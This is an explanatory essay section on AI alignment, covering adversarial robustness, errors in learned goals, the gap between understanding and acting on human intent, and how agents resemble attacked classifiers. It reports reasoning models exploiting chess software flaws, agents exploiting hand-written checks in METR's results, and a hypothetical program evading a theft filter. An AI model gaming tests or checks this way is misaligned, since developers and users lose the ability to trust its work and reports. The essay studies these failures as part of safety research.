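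In 2023, Gleave and McLean estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. They set a low standard for a solution, requiring only that nobody could exploit a system in practice to cause a catastrophe. The problem could count as solved even if an attacker could permanently trick AI systems into giving up 10% more resources in a trade. They recommended making helpers more robust and also looking for methods that still work when a helper is vulnerable.

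### How much harm small errors would do

An error in a learned goal may not matter much. Yudkowsky once argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, a powerful system that valued good experiences but had nothing like boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave it out. Grace recalls one generated face made of neon green goo, but expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

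Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different conclusions on different occasions. If an AI system's values were no further from yours than another person's are, a future it shaped might be no worse for you than one that person shaped. So anyone arguing that a learned goal would be harmful has to show that it will be too far from people's values, not just imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is.

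A simple calculation shows when small errors are safe. Suppose a system's score for an option never differs from the option's true value by more than *e*, and the system picks the highest score. Call the truly best option *b* and the chosen one *c*. The score of *b* is at least its value minus *e*, and *c* scores at least as well as *b*. The value of *c* is at least its own score minus *e*, so

value of *c* ≥ value of *b* − 2*e*.

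If the best sandwich is worth 90 points and no score is off by more than 3, the system's choice is worth at least 84, no matter how many sandwiches it considers. Barnett and Gillen accept that errors limited in this way do little harm. They worry about goals that are badly wrong in some regions, for example because training left a few dimensions unspecified.

A low average error gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example with one strange option in a million, the score was almost perfect on average, but a wide search still ended at a strange option. Image classifiers have a similar pattern of errors. They are highly accurate on ordinary pictures but make some enormous mistakes on other inputs. Adversarial examples are therefore a serious objection to concluding that a goal is safe because it performs well on average.

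The comparison with faces also mixes two tasks. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a system with a goal may search for the best outcome. CLIP gives typical photographs of bedrooms reasonable scores, but its highest scores for "a photo of a bedroom" include images that look like noise. Developers can also ask a generator for something rare, which brings its task closer to a search. In a comment on Davis's essay, a reader imagines a video game that random button presses would win less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a program were trained on a million random games, its training data would almost certainly contain no wins. If someone then asked it for a winning game, nothing in that data would show whether its answer was right.

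Image generators handle many unusual requests well, such as requests for scenes that no photograph shows. This is some evidence for Grace's view, though people usually notice at once if a picture has gone wrong. People recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising a good plan for a society, so the examples from which an AI system learns about good plans may contain unnoticed errors.

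### Knowing what people mean

Language models make it harder to believe that machines will misunderstand simple requests. A current model will very probably answer no if asked whether a person who ordered a sandwich would accept one a millimetre wide. Some people conclude that the problem of conveying goals to machines is largely solved. They reason that a system that can state what people mean can also act on it.

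An AI system needs to be able to describe what people want, but it can do so without acting on it. A swindler, for example, may understand perfectly well what customers think they are buying and still cheat them. A language model learns to describe what people want by training to predict text and answer questions. Something else may determine what it does during a long task, such as a later stage of training that rewarded it for passing software tests. If those tests had flaws, that training may have favoured exploiting them, even though the model can explain why nobody would want this.

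Barnett and Gillen describe how a system can learn a goal that differs from the one its trainers intended. Trainers might want a program to make money legally and penalise it when it steals. The program may then learn the goal "make money" together with a separate filter that blocks actions resembling theft. It would seem to respect the law until it found a method that the filter didn't recognise, such as hiring someone else to steal. In their chess example, a program learns to favour moves that keep its bishops far apart, but its goal is still to win. When it searches further ahead, it overrides this preference whenever it needs to in order to win.

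There is some evidence of such a gap in real systems. The reasoning models that exploited flaws in chess software often did so after inferring that they couldn't win by legal play, so they must have had some grasp of the difference between legal play and the exploits. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that a task forbids, and a model that does this has usually had the chance to read the prohibition. Neither case is conclusive, because an instruction to win might seem to permit any method, and METR notes that the wording of tasks affects how often models cheat.

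Developers could try to close the gap between the specified goal and what people meant by having the model predict, before each action, whether the user would accept the result. This should prevent many ordinary failures. But the model's predictions then become the specified criterion, and a search over many plans may find one that the model predicts the user would accept but the user would actually reject. This is the same problem as with the actor and grader, except that one model fills both roles. The check is safest when the plans come from a source that mostly proposes sensible ones and has no incentive to get past the check.

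Machines' ability to state what people mean is still real progress. Hibbard's proposal needed a separate detector of happiness, with no knowledge of the world beyond faces, voices and bodies. A language model that acts already has the relevant knowledge, and training might only need to make the model use it. A model's answers to questions about sandwiches can't show whether current training does this reliably, so its behaviour has to be tested under pressure.

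### People as judges

The argument so far has treated people's judgments as the standard, but Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, suggests that human values may have adversarial examples too. People's judgments developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and Dai suspects they make sense only within that range. Outside it, a persuasive but wrong argument might lead people to approve of almost anything. He thinks cults and conspiracy theories may already be examples of this, and he expects a powerful AI system to find much more effective ones.

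People can be wrong about their own values, because their reactions can differ from their considered judgments. For example, they often regret a choice after they have slept on it or heard the other side. Dai's worry also applies to considered judgments, since someone could influence which arguments people hear and in what order. For cases as strange as Waismann's revived cat, there may be no settled answer to distort.

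People have some protection against adversarial examples because they can reason explicitly about a case that feels wrong, and become suspicious when their reasoning and intuition disagree. Dai replies that reasoning and intuition can fail in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

Evidence from vision gives limited support for the comparison. Fort doubts that any tiny change to a picture could make a person with normal viewing time mistake a cat for a rocket. Gaziv and colleagues got people to see a different animal, but with much larger changes than those that fool ordinary classifiers. Their participants misperceived pictures they saw only at a glance, and nobody has done a comparable experiment on considered moral judgments.

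If Dai is right, adding human labels for strange cases will stop helping at some point. People can correct a classifier that accepts static as a cat because the error is obvious to them, but they can't correct an AI system's judgment of a plan that misleads both them and the system in the same way.

### How far language-model agents resemble classifiers

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. It differs from a classifier under attack in several ways that affect the argument.

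| | Image classifier under attack | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches for high scores | An outside attacker | Developers' training programs, and sometimes the agent |
| What the search can vary | Every pixel, in tiny steps | Words and actions that are possible in its surroundings |
| Information about the scorer | Often its weights and gradient | Usually the task, its files and any results |
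| Opportunity to notice a mistake | None in a single classification | The agent can test its work, reconsider or ask |

The adversarial panda image is a poor model of how an agent is likely to fail at a task, because an agent doesn't normally have access to the gradient of its user's approval. Some adversarial examples may also reflect how a network processes pixels more than what it has learned about pandas. For example, an attack on the image encoder of a vision-language model can succeed even if the language model has a good concept of a panda.

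The resemblance is much closer when developers train a language model against a reward model, because training repeatedly changes the language model in whatever direction raises a learned score. Gao and colleagues measured the over-optimisation that would be expected from this argument.

Classifiers are also a good model for the limits of testing. A search found errors in Gilmer's network that millions of random tests had missed, and KataGo lost to variations of attacks it had learned to defend against. Likewise, if a developer fixes each form of cheating that testers report, the agent may avoid those forms and cheat in other ways. A language model might generalise from the corrections better than KataGo did, because its broader knowledge lets it relate them to a description of what the developer wants.

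METR's 2026 results don't show how much this helps. The agent exploited hand-written checks, and the results don't show whether it was pursuing a flawed learned concept of success, or understood the intended task but had learned to prefer passing the checks.

If other agents behave like the models in the chess experiments, they will look for edge cases mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, so a developer who tests an agent only on tasks it can complete honestly may not see the problem.
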